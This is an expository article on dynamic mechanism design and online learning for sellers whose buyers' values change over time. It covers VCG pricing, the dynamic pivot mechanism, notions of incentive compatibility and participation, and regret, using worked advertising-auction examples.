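# Selling repeatedly to agents whose preferences change: dynamic mechanism design and learning

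## What is the seller's problem when values change?

Dynamic mechanism design is the study of how to allocate goods and set payments over many periods when buyers keep learning what the goods are worth to them. A typical case is an online platform that sells one advertising slot every day to one of the same few firms. A hotel chain wants the slot badly before a holiday weekend and hardly at all when its rooms are full. A new shoe brand gets little from its first advertisement and more once people recognise the name. The platform may want to give each slot to the firm that gains most from it, or to earn as much as it can. Either way, it needs to know what the slot is worth to each firm that day, and only the firms know. The platform should not expect honest answers if reporting a high value raises a firm's bill or reporting a low one gets it a better price next month.

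The same difficulty arises in less obvious settings. *Optimal Mechanism Design in Sequential Decision Making Processes* (Lyu, 2024) describes an airline whose cheap spring fares reduce its passengers' desire to travel in autumn. *Dynamic Mechanism Design* (Bergemann and Välimäki, 2017), a survey of the field, starts with gym memberships and mobile phone contracts, where the customer knows how much she values the service now but can only guess how much she will value it in a year.

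A mechanism is a rule that turns agents' reports into an allocation and payments. An agent's type is her private information about her own values, and in a dynamic problem it may change from one period to the next. Nearly all the work in this area assumes quasilinear utility, meaning that an agent of type θ who receives allocation x and pays p has utility v(x, θ) − p. Payments then move money between parties without changing total utility, so social welfare, the sum of everyone's utility including the seller's, depends only on the allocation. An allocation is efficient if it maximizes social welfare. Bergemann and Välimäki also let the seller commit at the outset to a mechanism for the whole relationship. Without commitment, a buyer who reports a high value today has good reason to fear that the seller will charge her more tomorrow.

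### One slot, one day

Suppose the platform sells a single slot once. It is worth 10 to the hotel chain, 7 to the shoe brand and 4 to a bakery, in thousands of dollars. The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism asks each firm for a bid, chooses the allocation with the highest total value according to the bids, and charges each firm the loss that its presence causes the others:

price of i = (most the others could gain if i were absent) − (what the others gain in the chosen allocation)

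The hotel wins the slot. Without the hotel, the shoe brand would win and the other two firms would gain 7 in total. With the hotel they gain nothing, so the hotel pays 7 and keeps 3. Removing the shoe brand or the bakery would not change what the other firms gain, so both pay zero. With one item, this is the sealed-bid auction in which the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid.

Both terms of the price of 7 are sums of other firms' bids, so the hotel's own bid matters only through its effect on who wins. The hotel gets the slot for 7 if it bids anything above 7, and gives up a gain of 3 if it bids less. If the slot were worth only 5 to the hotel, a bid of 8 would win it at a loss of 2.

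The argument does not depend on there being one item. Put the price into agent i's utility and it becomes

utility of i = (total value of the chosen allocation to everyone, i included) − (most the others could gain without i)

Agent i cannot change the last term. The term before it is social welfare, which the mechanism maximises if she reports her values truthfully, so she can do no better than to report them truthfully. Her payoff is the amount her presence adds to total welfare, here 10 − 7 = 3, which Bergemann and Välimäki call her marginal contribution. The idea extends to many periods because an "allocation" can also be a whole plan for a month of slots.

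### When today's sale changes tomorrow's values

The standard model for such a plan is a Markov decision process (MDP), in which the next state is random, with probabilities that depend on the current state and the action taken. The state holds whatever matters for the future, the action is the seller's allocation, and each agent has a reward function that gives her value for each allocation in each state. In the episodic version, the process runs for H steps from a fixed starting state and then restarts. A policy is a rule that gives the seller's action in each state, and its value is its average total reward per episode.

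In a two-day episode, the slot is always worth 10 to the hotel and 4 to the bakery. It is worth 7 to the shoe brand while the brand is unknown and 18 once it is known. Advertising the brand on day one makes it known by day two with probability 1/2. Serving the firm with the highest value each day gives the hotel both slots, for a total value of 20. Serving the shoe brand on day one and whichever firm values the slot most on day two has an expected total value of 7 + ½·18 + ½·10 = 21. The platform therefore has to pass over the highest bidder on day one to be efficient.

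An auction that leads firms to bid their true values and produces an efficient outcome on a single day may do neither when the platform repeats it. Suppose the platform holds the one-day auction twice and both firms know all these figures. On day two they have no future to consider, so they bid their true values. The hotel gains 3 if the shoe brand is still unknown, and the shoe brand wins and gains 18 − 10 = 8 if it has become known. Winning on day one is therefore worth 7 + ½·8 = 11 to the shoe brand. It is worth 11.5 to the hotel, which gets 10 that day and avoids an expected loss of 1.5 on day two. Both firms bid more than their value for the day, the hotel wins, and total value is 20 instead of the efficient 21.

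Economists often use "value function" for what an agent gets from an allocation, but in reinforcement learning, the study of how to learn good policies by trial, the same phrase means the expected total reward under a policy. In *Pessimism meets VCG*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2022) call the first a "reward function" to keep the two apart, which is safer.

### The price of not knowing

Now suppose the platform doesn't know the chance p that one advertisement makes the shoe brand known. Starting with the brand is worth 7 + 18p + 10(1 − p) = 17 + 8p, which is more than the 20 from starting with the hotel whenever p is above 3/8. If p is 1/2, each episode that starts with the hotel is worth 1 less than one that starts with the brand.

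Regret is the sum of such shortfalls over all rounds, measured against what the seller would do if she knew everything. A platform that always starts with the hotel has a regret of 1,000 after 1,000 episodes, and its average loss stays at 1 per episode. If a platform instead chooses wrongly in 50 episodes while it learns and correctly after that, its regret stops at 50, and its average loss falls from 0.05 per episode after 1,000 episodes to 0.005 after 10,000. Researchers therefore look for regret that grows more slowly than the number of rounds T, and they debate how much more slowly. After a million rounds, for example, √T is 1,000 and T^(2/3) is 10,000.

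A single measure of regret is not enough when there are prices. If the platform follows the best policy but overcharges the hotel by 1 in each of T episodes, welfare regret is zero, the hotel's regret is T and the platform's is −T. *Learning Dynamic Mechanisms in Unknown Environments* (Lyu, Meng and colleagues, 2022) therefore bounds regret separately for welfare, the seller and the agents.

Sample complexity is the amount of data the seller needs to come within a given error of the target. After K episodes that began with the shoe brand, the share in which the name caught on typically differs from p by about 0.5/√K. With 16 episodes, the typical error is 0.125, which equals the gap between 1/2 and 3/8, so the platform could easily draw the wrong conclusion. With 100 episodes, the error falls to 0.05. Reducing the error tenfold takes a hundred times as much data. In harder problems, the guarantees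 can be weaker. Lyu, Wang and colleagues prove an error of order K^(−1/3) for a mechanism computed from K recorded episodes, and at that rate a tenfold reduction takes a thousand times as much data. The seller also needs the right kind of data, because episodes that began with the hotel provide no information about p, however many there are.

### Three kinds of change

The shoe brand's value depended on what the platform did, but values may also follow a random process that the seller does not affect, as a hotel's bookings rise and fall with the season. Pavan's (2017) survey chapter, *Dynamic Mechanism Design*, uses this case for its simplest model, in which the distribution of a buyer's value in one period depends only on her value in the period before. If each day's slot is also separate from the next, the efficient allocation needs no planning, since today's choice cannot affect tomorrow's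 values. The difficulty comes entirely from private information, because the seller also learns something about tomorrow's value from a buyer's report about today's. The process itself is comparatively easy to learn. Lyu points out that a seller can estimate seasonal trends by recording how values are distributed in each period.

When past allocations affect how values change, the seller has to both plan and experiment. Lyu's airline cannot tell from its old records whether low fares in January would raise or lower demand in November if it has never tried them. In advertising, past wins can either raise or lower the value of another display. *DynamAuction* (2026), a simulated environment for repeated advertising auctions, makes the value of each display depend on the buyer's past wins and accounts for saturation and how recent those wins were. Pavan's survey places several well-known models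 in this class, including auctions of goods whose worth bidders discover only by using them. In those auctions, if the seller never serves a new bidder, neither of them learns what the good is worth to that bidder.

Values may also drift without following any law the seller knows. *Learning to Price Against a Moving Target* (Paes Leme, Sivan and colleagues, 2021) is motivated by display advertising, where a buyer's bid often depends on how its spending so far compares with a daily target. The platform sees neither the target nor the formula and can only assume that both change smoothly, so the paper limits how far the value can move from one round to the next. *Optimal Contextual Pricing in Non-Stationary Environments* (Feng and Rezaeimoghadam, 2026) instead limits the total movement over all rounds to a budget V, which the seller knows. With V = 5 and 10,000 rounds, a value between 0 and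 1 could jump from one end to the other five times, or move by 0.0005 every round.

When values drift, the best price moves too, which changes how regret should be measured. Paes Leme and colleagues give the example of a value that climbs from 0 to 1 in tiny steps, descends again and repeats. Over T rounds, a seller who always knew the value would collect about T/2. The best fixed price, one half, sells half the time and collects about T/4. A seller who matched that revenue would have almost no regret by the older benchmark but would earn only half of what was available, so both papers compare revenue with the buyer's full value in every round. Both also assume that a buyer purchases whenever the price is no higher than her value. This is harmless in Feng and Rezaeimoghadam's model, where a new buyer arrives each round and has no later price to influence. In the model of Paes Leme and colleagues,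 the same buyer returns, and a patient one might gain by refusing a few prices below her value to bring later prices down.

### Who sees the state

The seller's problem also depends on who can observe the state that drives the values. If the platform can track web searches for the shoe brand, then whether the brand is "known" or "unknown" is a public state. The brand's private information is its pair of values, 7 and 18, which do not change. If only the brand can tell whether its campaign is working, the state is private and part of the brand's type, so the platform has to ask the brand about it again every day.

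In Bergemann and Välimäki's general model, each agent privately observes her own type at the start of every period, while everyone knows from the beginning how types evolve and what each type is worth. Economists usually assume, as this model does, that the seller knows these rules but doesn't observe the current state (here, the agents' types). Most papers on learning VCG prices assume the opposite, that the seller observes the state but doesn't know the rules. Lyu's dissertation has a model in between. A public context, such as a measure of current demand, determines the probability distribution of the buyer's private type, and the seller's allocations affect the context.

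The reward functions that Lyu, Wang and colleagues describe as changing with time change only within an episode, where an agent's reward can depend on the step as well as on the public state. Each episode starts from the same state with the same reward functions. If an episode is a week, the hotel may value Saturday's slot more than Monday's, and more in a busy market than in a slow one, but its value for a Saturday slot in a busy market is the same in week 1 and in week 50. This lets a seller pool data across episodes, but it rules out a firm whose tastes change permanently. Leon and Etesami (2025), in *Online Learning for Dynamic Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Mechanism in Sequential Auctions under Unknown Environments*, remove the restart and let one market run indefinitely, but they also keep each bidder's reward function over states and allocations fixed.

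### From regulated firms to learning sellers

The subject began with regulation. *Regulation Information in a continuing Relationship* (Baron and Besanko, 1984) studied a regulator who commits to a policy for the whole period and a firm whose costs may change in ways that only the firm can observe. *Dynamic Mechanism Design* (Pavan, Segal and Toikka, 2014) traces later work through Courty and Li's 2000 study of advance ticket sales and Battaglini's 2005 study of a buyer whose type switches between two levels. Bergemann and Välimäki in 2010, and Athey and Segal in 2013, worked out efficient mechanisms for many periods. Pavan and colleagues then gave a general treatment of incentives and revenue, with many agents and with information that may depend on past allocations. Parkes and Singh had brought in the MDP in 2003, and an early application priced Wi-Fi at Starbucks. These designs assumed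 that the law of change, or the best policy, was known. Kandasamy and colleagues dropped that kind of assumption in 2020 for a VCG problem without states, the two 2022 papers led by Lyu added states, and the work on markets that never restart followed. The economic theory is also still growing. *A Theory of Dynamic Mechanism Design with Endogenous Information and Hidden Actions* (Tian, 2026) adds agents whose unseen actions help produce the information that later reports convey.

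The table sets out the main models by what the seller sees, what she hears and what she knows.

| Model | Who sees the state | What agents report, and when | Does the seller know the law? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bergemann and Välimäki | Each agent sees her own type | Current type, every period before the allocation | Yes |
| Lyu, Meng and colleagues | Public | Reward functions in advance, or realised rewards after the seller acts | No; she learns it over repeated episodes |
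| Lyu, Wang and colleagues | Public | Realised rewards after each action | No; she has K recorded episodes |
| Leon and Etesami | Public | A sealed bid each round, on the reward received | No; she learns it in a market that never restarts |
| Lyu, single-buyer model | Context public, type private | Current type, at each step before the allocation | No; she learns it by experiment |
| Paes Leme and colleagues | Only the buyer knows her value | Nothing; she accepts or refuses a price | No known law; each change is bounded |
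| Feng and Rezaeimoghadam | Context public, other features private | Nothing; she accepts or refuses a price | No law; she knows a limit on total change |

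## When is truthful reporting optimal in every period?

When the platform repeated its auction, the hotel and the shoe brand overbid even though both knew every figure in advance. In most models of changing values, some of the information arrives over time, and only one agent sees it.

A seller has one item to sell in each of two periods. Bidder 2 values each item at 6. Bidder 1 values the first item at 4. If she wins it, her value for the second is 16 or 4 with equal probability, and only she learns which. If she does not win it, her value for the second is 2. Both bidders know these rules, and nobody discounts the future. Bidder 1 is roughly like a firm that has to use a piece of software before it can tell what a second licence would be worth.

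Suppose the seller holds a second-price auction in each period and bidder 2 bids 6 both times. In the second period, it is optimal for bidder 1 to bid her true value. If she also bids her true value of 4 in the first period, she loses both items and earns nothing. If she bids 7 instead, she wins the first item at a price of 6, a loss of 2. After this win, her second value is 16 half the time, so she wins again at 6 and gains 10. Otherwise it is 4 and she loses the second auction. On average she earns −2 + ½·10 = 3.

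Her honesty would also reduce total value. If bidder 2 wins both items, total value is 12. If bidder 1 wins the first item and the second goes to whoever values it more, the expected total is 4 + ½·16 + ½·6 = 15.

Her overbidding does not solve the problem, because bidder 2 can look ahead too. If he wins the first item, bidder 1 bids only 2 for the second, and he gains 4 on it. If he loses the first, he gains 2 on the second half the time, or 1 on average. Winning the first item is therefore worth 6 + 4 − 1 = 9 to him, and it is worth 4 + 5 = 9 to bidder 1. Both bid 9, and a coin toss decides whether the outcome is efficient. Bidder 2 bids partly to face a weaker rival for the second item, which saves him money at the seller's expense but adds nothing to total value.

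Other one-shot mechanisms fail in the same way. Liu, who studies agents whose information affects one another's values, gives the example of Crémer and McLean's mechanism, which uses lotteries to reward honesty when agents' private information is correlated. It stops working if the seller simply repeats it each period, because agents then have more opportunities to deviate.

### Current utility plus continuation utility

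Suppose the seller asks each agent for her type in every period. Let m be the record so far, meaning all past reports and allocations. An agent with true type θ who reports r gets some utility now, u(r; θ, m). She also gets a continuation utility C(r; θ, m), the total she can expect from all later periods if she is honest from then on. Honesty is best in this period if, for every possible r,

u(θ; θ, m) + C(θ; θ, m) ≥ u(r; θ, m) + C(r; θ, m)

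A second-price auction guarantees only that honesty maximizes the first term. In the first period of the example, bidder 1 does better by reporting 7, which gives her −2 + 5, than by honestly reporting 4, which gives her 0 + 0.

An agent's report affects later periods in two ways. It can change the allocation, which in turn can change her later values, as in this example. The seller may also use the recorded report to set later prices, so an agent may lie now to pay less later. To make truthful reporting optimal in the example, the seller needs allocations and payments that account for the second period when the first item is sold.

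### What an agent knows about the others

The two sums also depend on what the other agents report. Economists use three main versions of incentive compatibility, each with a different assumption about those reports.

| Version | Honesty is best for her... | What she may know about others' current types | What she assumes about others' reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominant-strategy | against every plan the others might follow | Anything | Nothing; others may lie or react to what she does |
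| Periodic ex post | after every history and for every combination of others' current types | Everything | Others are honest now and later |
| Bayesian | on average over others' current types, given her beliefs | Only what she can infer from the rules and from what she has seen | Others have been honest and will stay honest |

All three versions average over types that nobody has learned yet, which is why Bergemann and Välimäki's survey adds "periodic" to the name of the second. An agent who sees everyone's current type might find it best to report honestly, then learn something next month that makes her wish she had reported differently.

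The Bayesian version comes in several strengths. Bergemann and Välimäki call a mechanism interim incentive compatible if truthful reporting is a best response after every history. Pavan and colleagues use a slightly weaker condition, which requires truthful reporting to be optimal only for an agent who has been truthful so far. They also assume that she is certain the others have reported truthfully, and that her beliefs about them depend on her own reports and allocations but not on her true types. The weakest version requires only that, at the outset, no agent has a better plan than always reporting truthfully.

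A small example shows how the Bayesian version can fail the stricter test. A buyer values an item at 6, and her only rival values it at 2 or 10 with equal chance. The seller gives the item to whoever reports the higher value and charges the buyer the *expected* loss that her report causes the rival, whether or not she wins. If she reports 6, she wins only against a value of 2, so she pays ½·2 = 1 and gains ½·6 − 1 = 2 on average. If she reports more than 10, she always wins but pays 6 and gains nothing. If she reports less than 2, she never wins and pays nothing, so reporting truthfully is best. But if yesterday's sale revealed that the rival's value is 10, she would rather report less than 2, because by reporting 6 she would lose the item and still pay 1.

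In a single period, the seller can avoid this problem by collecting all reports at once. Over many periods, agents keep learning about each other from past outcomes. In *An Efficient Dynamic Mechanism*, Athey and Segal (2013) had to account for this learning to build an efficient, Bayesian incentive-compatible mechanism in which the agents' payments sum to zero.

The seller may therefore want to reveal as little as possible. A report that is best whatever an agent learns is also best on average, but the reverse may not be true. Pavan and colleagues let each agent see only her own type and allocation, not even her own payments, when they derive the conditions that every incentive-compatible mechanism must meet. If a mechanism is periodic ex post incentive compatible, the seller can publish every report and allocation, as Bergemann and Välimäki assume she does. Kakade, Lobel and Nazerzadeh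 (2011) call this notion "rather strong" in *Optimal Dynamic Mechanism Design and the Virtual Pivot Mechanism*.

The dominant-strategy version is usually too demanding. Suppose the seller, aiming for efficiency, responds to bidder 1's honest report by selling her the first item at 6, and then holds the ordinary auction for the second. The first sale is good for bidder 1 only because she expects to gain 5 later. But bidder 2 might plan to report 6 in the second period if he won the first item and 20 if he lost it. Against that plan, she never wins the second item, and her honest first report costs her 2. The plan is foolish, since half the time bidder 2 pays 16 for something worth 6 to him, but a dominant strategy has to be best against foolish plans too. In a one-shot auction, bidder 2 bids without seeing what happened to bidder 1, so a bid of 20 can stop her from winning but cannot make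 her honest bid a mistake.

Bergemann and Välimäki therefore warn that efficient dynamic mechanisms do not in general have dominant strategies. One exception is when private information never changes and agents report it once, before the first period. No agent can then react to another's report, so the one-shot VCG argument applies to whole plans. Another exception is when there is only one buyer. The three versions then coincide because there are no other agents' reports to consider.

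### One lie at a time

An agent who meets the seller repeatedly can plan a series of lies, choosing each one to prepare for the next. With two possible types and ten periods, there are 2,046 sequences of types she might have seen when she makes a report. A plan specifies one of two reports for each sequence, so there are 2^2046 plans. The inequality above covers only single lies followed by honesty, which leaves 2,046 cases to check, one for each combination of past reports and current type.

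It is enough to rule out profitable single lies. Lyu proves this for one buyer and a fixed number of steps by working backwards from the last step. He calls the single-lie condition stage incentive compatibility.

The argument works backward from the last period, where a plan can involve at most one lie, and the condition ensures that a single lie is no better than honesty. One period earlier, any plan starts with some report r. Whatever type and record the agent has when she reaches the last period, being honest there is at least as good for her as following the plan. The plan is therefore worth at most u(r; θ, m) + C(r; θ, m), the value of reporting r and being honest afterwards. By the condition, this is no more than the value of honesty in both periods. The same step applies to each earlier period, back to the first.

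The proof also covers the case where the condition holds only approximately. If no single lie gains more than ε, each step back in the proof adds at most ε, so no plan over H periods gains more than Hε. This bound is useful for a seller who has to estimate the right payments from data.

The argument requires that honesty be best from each period on, even for an agent who has already lied. Suppose a buyer's value is high on both of two days and can never change. Reporting "low" lowers her price by 2 that day, and the seller fines her 5 if her two reports differ. She loses 3 by lying once but gains 4 by lying on both days, because her reports then match. The condition fails on the second day after a false first report, and a seller who checked only the incentives of buyers who had been honest so far would not notice.

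The seller often does not have to check separately that truthful reporting is optimal after every history of false reports. Pavan and colleagues use Markov environments, in which an agent's future depends on her current type and on past allocations but not on her earlier types. A buyer who lied yesterday then faces the same choice as a buyer with the same type today who made the same report truthfully yesterday. If honesty is optimal for the truthful buyer, it is also optimal for the one who lied. This is easy to see in the two-period model in Yoon's *Dynamic Mechanism Design* (2021), an elementary introduction, where the second-period constraint contains the type the buyer reported in the first period but not her true one. The argument does not apply to the buyer who faces the fine, because her value is permanent. Nobody whose value was truly low yesterday can have a high value today, so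 there is no truthful buyer to compare her with.

Lyu's model avoids this difficulty because the buyer's type at each step is drawn at random from a distribution that depends only on the public context, and Lyu's condition covers every possible history of reports, true or false. With several agents, the proof also requires the others to keep reporting truthfully after one agent lies, which the periodic ex post and Bayesian versions assume.

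The proof starts from the last period, but it extends to a relationship that never ends if the agent discounts the future and her utility in each period has a fixed bound. Suppose an endless plan of lying gained her 1 in total. Far enough ahead, everything still to come is worth less than 1/2 to her whatever she does, so she could switch to honesty at that point and still gain. But this would be a profitable plan with only finitely many periods of lying, which the backward argument has already ruled out.

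Pavan and colleagues note that an agent who reports each type before learning the next has fewer ways to lie than one who knows all her types at the start and reports them together. In the two-period example, bidder 1 cannot make her first report depend on whether her second value will be 16 or 4. With fewer possible lies to deter, the seller can implement a wider range of allocation rules.

### Why the seller can ask for types directly

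Real sellers use bids, menus of contracts and negotiations, but a direct mechanism, which simply asks agents for their types, can do as well. This follows from the dynamic revelation principle, which Bergemann and Välimäki trace to Myerson's work in 1986. An equilibrium is a set of plans in which no agent gains by changing hers alone. For any equilibrium of any mechanism, there is a direct mechanism with an equilibrium in which agents report their types honestly and the outcomes are the same.

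A direct mechanism builds the agents' own strategies into its rules. In the repeated auctions, both bidders bid 9 for the first item. The seller could replace the auction with a form that asks bidder 1 for her value and enters a bid of 9 for her if she writes 4. If her value is 4, she would have chosen that bid herself, so she has no reason to write anything else. A coin toss still decides who gets the item, with the same inefficiency as before. The revelation principle narrows the search for a good mechanism but does not guarantee that one exists. The direct mechanism may also have other equilibria in which agents lie.

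With many periods, the seller must also control what agents find out. In the version Pavan and colleagues use, each agent reports in confidence and learns only her own allocation. If the direct mechanism revealed reports that were secret in the original mechanism, an agent might discover a reason to lie, like the buyer who learned that her rival's value was 10. This version also doesn't specify what an agent does after lying, since she never lies in equilibrium.

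The principle also depends on the seller committing to the whole mechanism. If she doesn't, she cannot promise the outcome that makes truthful reporting worthwhile.

### Hidden actions

Agents often take actions the seller cannot see. For example, a firm that wins an advertising slot may or may not improve its website to make use of the visitors. A direct mechanism must then recommend actions as well as collect reports. *Polynomial-Time Optimal Equilibria with a Mediator in Extensive-Form Games* (2022) gives the general form of the revelation principle for games with a mediator. The players tell the mediator everything they know, the mediator tells each of them what to do, and no player gains by lying or disobeying.

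Tian works this out for long relationships in which hidden actions also affect what everyone learns later. In each period, agents observe their types and other private signals, send reports, and hear a recommended allocation and the payments. They then act in private, so the resulting allocation may differ from the recommended one. Their actions influence the next period's types and signals. Tian's equilibrium concept requires each agent's plan to be best in every period, both before she reports and after she hears the recommendation.

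A mechanism can deter lying alone and disobedience alone but still fail to deter a firm from doing both. Suppose the platform gives a free slot worth 3 to any firm that reports a promising campaign, and recommends that the firm spend 5 on its website. The spending brings in 8 if the campaign is promising and nothing otherwise. A firm with a promising campaign gains 3 − 5 + 8 = 6 by obeying and only 3 by keeping the money, so it obeys. A firm with a poor campaign gets 0 if it is honest. It loses 2 if it lies and then follows the recommendation, but gains 3 if it lies and keeps the money.

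Tian proves that two conditions together rule out all such combinations. First, the recommended action must be best for an agent after every report, including a false one. Second, honest reporting must do at least as well as any plan of false reports combined with the actions that best suit that plan. As with single lies, the first condition is demanding because it applies to agents who have already deviated. Here the firm with the poor campaign violates it.

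When an agent's past actions are private, her current type may not summarise what she knows about the future. Tian's direct mechanism therefore requires her to report in each period her whole private history of types, signals and actions.

Tian's version of the revelation principle relies on the strong assumption that every deviation in the direct mechanism matches a deviation in the original one, with the same probabilities for everything that follows, even after events that should never occur in equilibrium. The two mechanisms are much harder to match when agents can take hidden actions, because mechanisms that recommend the same allocations can still lead to different actions, and so to different information later. Tian points out that the Markov conditions of Pavan and colleagues do not rule this out on their own.

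Once the assumption holds, the proof is short, because any profitable deviation in the direct mechanism would also be profitable in the original. The hard part is verifying the assumption in a particular application. Tian offers a set of sufficient conditions, including that agents hold matching beliefs at every pair of corresponding histories in the two mechanisms. This care is needed because the revelation principle can fail under one standard definition of equilibrium and hold under another, as Sugaya and Wolitzky showed in a 2021 result, cited by Tian, for games with finitely many stages.

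### Whether to take part

Incentive compatibility compares honest reports with false ones. Individual rationality compares taking part honestly with staying out, which gives an agent zero. Over several periods it can mean at least three things:

- *Ex ante:* her expected total utility is at least zero before the relationship starts.
- *In each period:* whenever she considers leaving, what she can expect from now on is at least zero.
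- *Ex post:* her total utility is at least zero for every sequence of events that could occur.

Suppose bidder 1 pays 6 for the first item, and pays 6 for the second if her value for it turns out to be 16. Her total payoff is 8 or −2, each with probability 1/2, so she expects 3 and the plan is individually rational ex ante. It is also individually rational in each period, because she expects 3 at the start and then either 10 or 0 from the second period. It is not individually rational ex post, because half the time she ends up 2 worse off than if she had not taken part.

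The timing of payments matters only for the middle test. If the seller lets her take the first item now and pay the 6 in the second period, her possible totals are still 8 and −2. But if her second value is 4, she owes 6 and has nothing to gain by staying, so she would rather leave.

Papers use "ex post" for different tests. *The Dynamic Pivot Mechanism* (Bergemann and Välimäki, 2010) presents a mechanism that satisfies "ex post participation constraints" for all agents after all histories. Under these constraints, an agent may know everyone's current type but still averages over future types, so this is a strict form of the period-by-period test. Lyu uses the term for the buyer's realised total over the whole episode. Bidder 1's original payment plan passes Bergemann and Välimäki's test but fails Lyu's.

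## How can the seller allocate efficiently as private values evolve?

In the two-item example, selling the first item to bidder 1 raises expected total value from 12 to 15, but repeated second-price auctions decide who gets that item by a coin toss. A seller who knows how types evolve can do better by following the VCG principle that each agent pays for the loss she causes the others. However, part of that loss may fall in later periods and depend on types that nobody has learned yet. The dynamic pivot mechanism, which Bergemann and Välimäki published in 2010, splits the loss into one payment per period so that honest reporting is best in every period.

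### Marginal contributions, one period at a time

In each period, the seller chooses the allocation that is efficient for the types agents report. Each agent's type then changes at random, with probabilities that depend on her own current type and on the allocation. All agents have the same discount factor δ, so a gain of 1 next period is worth δ today.

Let W(θ) be the highest expected total value from this period on when the agents' current types are θ, and let W₋ᵢ(θ) be the same figure without agent i. Her marginal contribution is

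Mᵢ(θ) = W(θ) − W₋ᵢ(θ)

The mechanism is built to leave agent i with this expected payoff from every period onward, and not only at the outset. If she is to expect Mᵢ from today on and also from tomorrow on, today's share has to be the difference between the two:

mᵢ(today) = Mᵢ(today) − δ·E[Mᵢ(tomorrow)]

Bergemann and Välimäki call this her flow marginal contribution. Her payment is her value for today's allocation minus mᵢ, which works out as

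pᵢ = [others' value today without i − others' value today] + δ·[W₋ᵢ tomorrow after the allocation chosen without i − W₋ᵢ tomorrow after the actual allocation]

The first bracket is the ordinary VCG price. The second covers any lasting effect of today's allocation on the others. Both of its terms are calculated as if agent i leaves before tomorrow, so the payment is what the others lose if she leaves after taking part today instead of leaving immediately. If she stays, she pays tomorrow for the effect of taking part then.

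### The prices in the two-item example

Without bidder 1, bidder 2 would take both items for a total value of 12, so bidder 1's marginal contribution is 15 − 12 = 3. Without bidder 2, bidder 1 would take both for a total value of 4 + ½·16 + ½·4 = 14, so bidder 2's marginal contribution is 15 − 14 = 1.

Bidder 1 gets the first item and pays 6, because bidder 2 would have received it otherwise. The second bracket is zero, since bidder 2 values the second item at 6 whoever won the first. Bidder 2 pays nothing in the first period, because the seller would have given the item to bidder 1 even without him.

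| | Bidder 1 pays | Bidder 1 gains | Bidder 2 pays | Bidder 2 gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First item, to bidder 1 | 6 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Second item, if she values it at 16 | 6 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Second item, if she values it at 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Expected total | 9 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Bidder 1 pays the same amounts as in the earlier discussion of individual rationality, so she loses 2 on the first item and half the time never recovers the loss.

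In the repeated auctions, bidder 2 overbid for the first item to face a weaker rival for the second. Here the second bracket makes that unprofitable. If he exaggerated enough to win the first item, bidder 1 would lose 4 today, and her expected value for the second item would fall from 10 to 2. He would therefore pay 4 + 8 = 12 for the first item. He could then buy the second item for 2, but over both periods he would lose 2 instead of gaining 1.

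### Why honesty is optimal

It is enough to rule out a single lie followed by honesty. Suppose the others are honest and agent i will be honest from tomorrow on, when she can expect Mᵢ. Today her report affects her only through the allocation a that it brings about. Her value for a, minus her payment, plus her discounted future payoff is

vᵢ(a) − [W₋ᵢ(θ) − others' value of a − δ·E W₋ᵢ(tomorrow after a)] + δ·E[W(tomorrow after a) − W₋ᵢ(tomorrow after a)]

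The two copies of tomorrow's W₋ᵢ cancel, which leaves

everyone's value of a today + δ·E W(tomorrow after a) − W₋ᵢ(θ)

The first two terms add up to the total value of choosing a today and allocating efficiently afterwards. If agent i reports honestly, the seller chooses the allocation that maximises this sum, and her report cannot change the last term. She therefore cannot gain by lying, even if she knows everyone's current type.

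The proof uses private values to ensure that the seller can compute the others' value of a from their reports alone, so agent i can't lower her price by misreporting what the allocation is worth to them. It uses independence to ensure that agent i's type carries no information about how the others' types will change, so W₋ᵢ(θ) depends only on their types. The seller must also know the probabilities with which types change, because she chooses the allocation and sets the price using expectations about future types. In a one-shot VCG auction, the seller needs only the bids. Truthful reporting is optimal for agent i if the others also keep reporting truthfully, so the mechanism is periodic ex post incentive compatible, but truthful reporting is not a dominant strategy.

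If the seller can ignore an agent, that agent's marginal contribution is never negative, so no agent gains by leaving, whatever has happened so far. Agents also have good reason to invest in their own future values, as Bergemann and Välimäki point out in their survey. If better staff training raised the second item's value to bidder 1, she would receive the whole increase in social welfare, because W₋₁ would not change.

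The seller needs less commitment than in most long-term contracts. The efficient plan maximises total value from each period onward, so a seller who wants efficiency never has a reason to abandon it later. She only has to commit to the current period's payments.

### Charging for delay and for lost information

Prices in this mechanism can be far from those in a one-shot auction. Bergemann and Välimäki's first application is a facility that can complete one task per period. Suppose three firms have tasks worth 10, 7 and 4 when completed, and the discount factor δ is 0.9. It is efficient to complete the most valuable tasks first. In a one-shot auction, the first firm would pay 7. Here it pays less because the other two firms still get their turns, one period later. Their tasks would be worth 7 + 0.9·4 = 10.6 without the first firm, and are worth 0.9·7 + 0.81·4 = 9.54 with it. The first firm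 pays the difference, 1.06, which is the value the others lose by waiting.

In their second application, the seller repeatedly leases one object to bidders who learn its worth only by using it. The efficient rule is to serve the bidder with the highest Gittins index, a score that Gittins and Jones introduced in 1974. A bidder's index is the highest discounted average value per period that the seller could get by serving that bidder and choosing when to stop. The seller can compute it from what is known about that bidder alone.

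Suppose a hotel values an advertising slot at 95 every day and a bakery at 50. A new brand's value is either 100 or 0, with equal chance, and the brand needs one slot to find out which. With δ at 0.9, the brand's index is about 91. This exceeds its expected value of 50 because the seller could drop the brand after a bad first day. The index is still below 95, so the hotel gets every slot. Without the hotel, the seller would try the brand on the first day, then keep it if its value was 100 and switch to the bakery if it was 0. Expected value would be 50 on the first day and 75 on each later day, for a discounted average of 0.1·50 + 0.9·75 = 72.5. The hotel therefore pays 72.5 a day, although neither rival expects more than 50 from today's slot, because the price includes the value of the rivals' chance to experiment. The price stays the same as long as the hotel keeps winning, because the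 losers learn nothing new.

An agent may have to pay even when she gets nothing. Suppose there is no hotel, the seller can sell the slot only once, today or later, and the brand will learn its value by tomorrow even without the slot. Selling today is worth 50, and waiting is worth 0.9·(½·100 + ½·50) = 67.5. The seller waits, and each firm pays 5 today because its presence delays a sale to the other firm that would have been worth 50 today and only 45 tomorrow.

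### Must the payments fall in these periods?

Agents care about the discounted total of what they pay, so the seller might try to spare bidder 1 her early loss by charging her 4 for the first item and 10 for the second. Bidder 1 would still pay 9 on average, would still want the second item only when she values it at 16, and would never end up with a loss.

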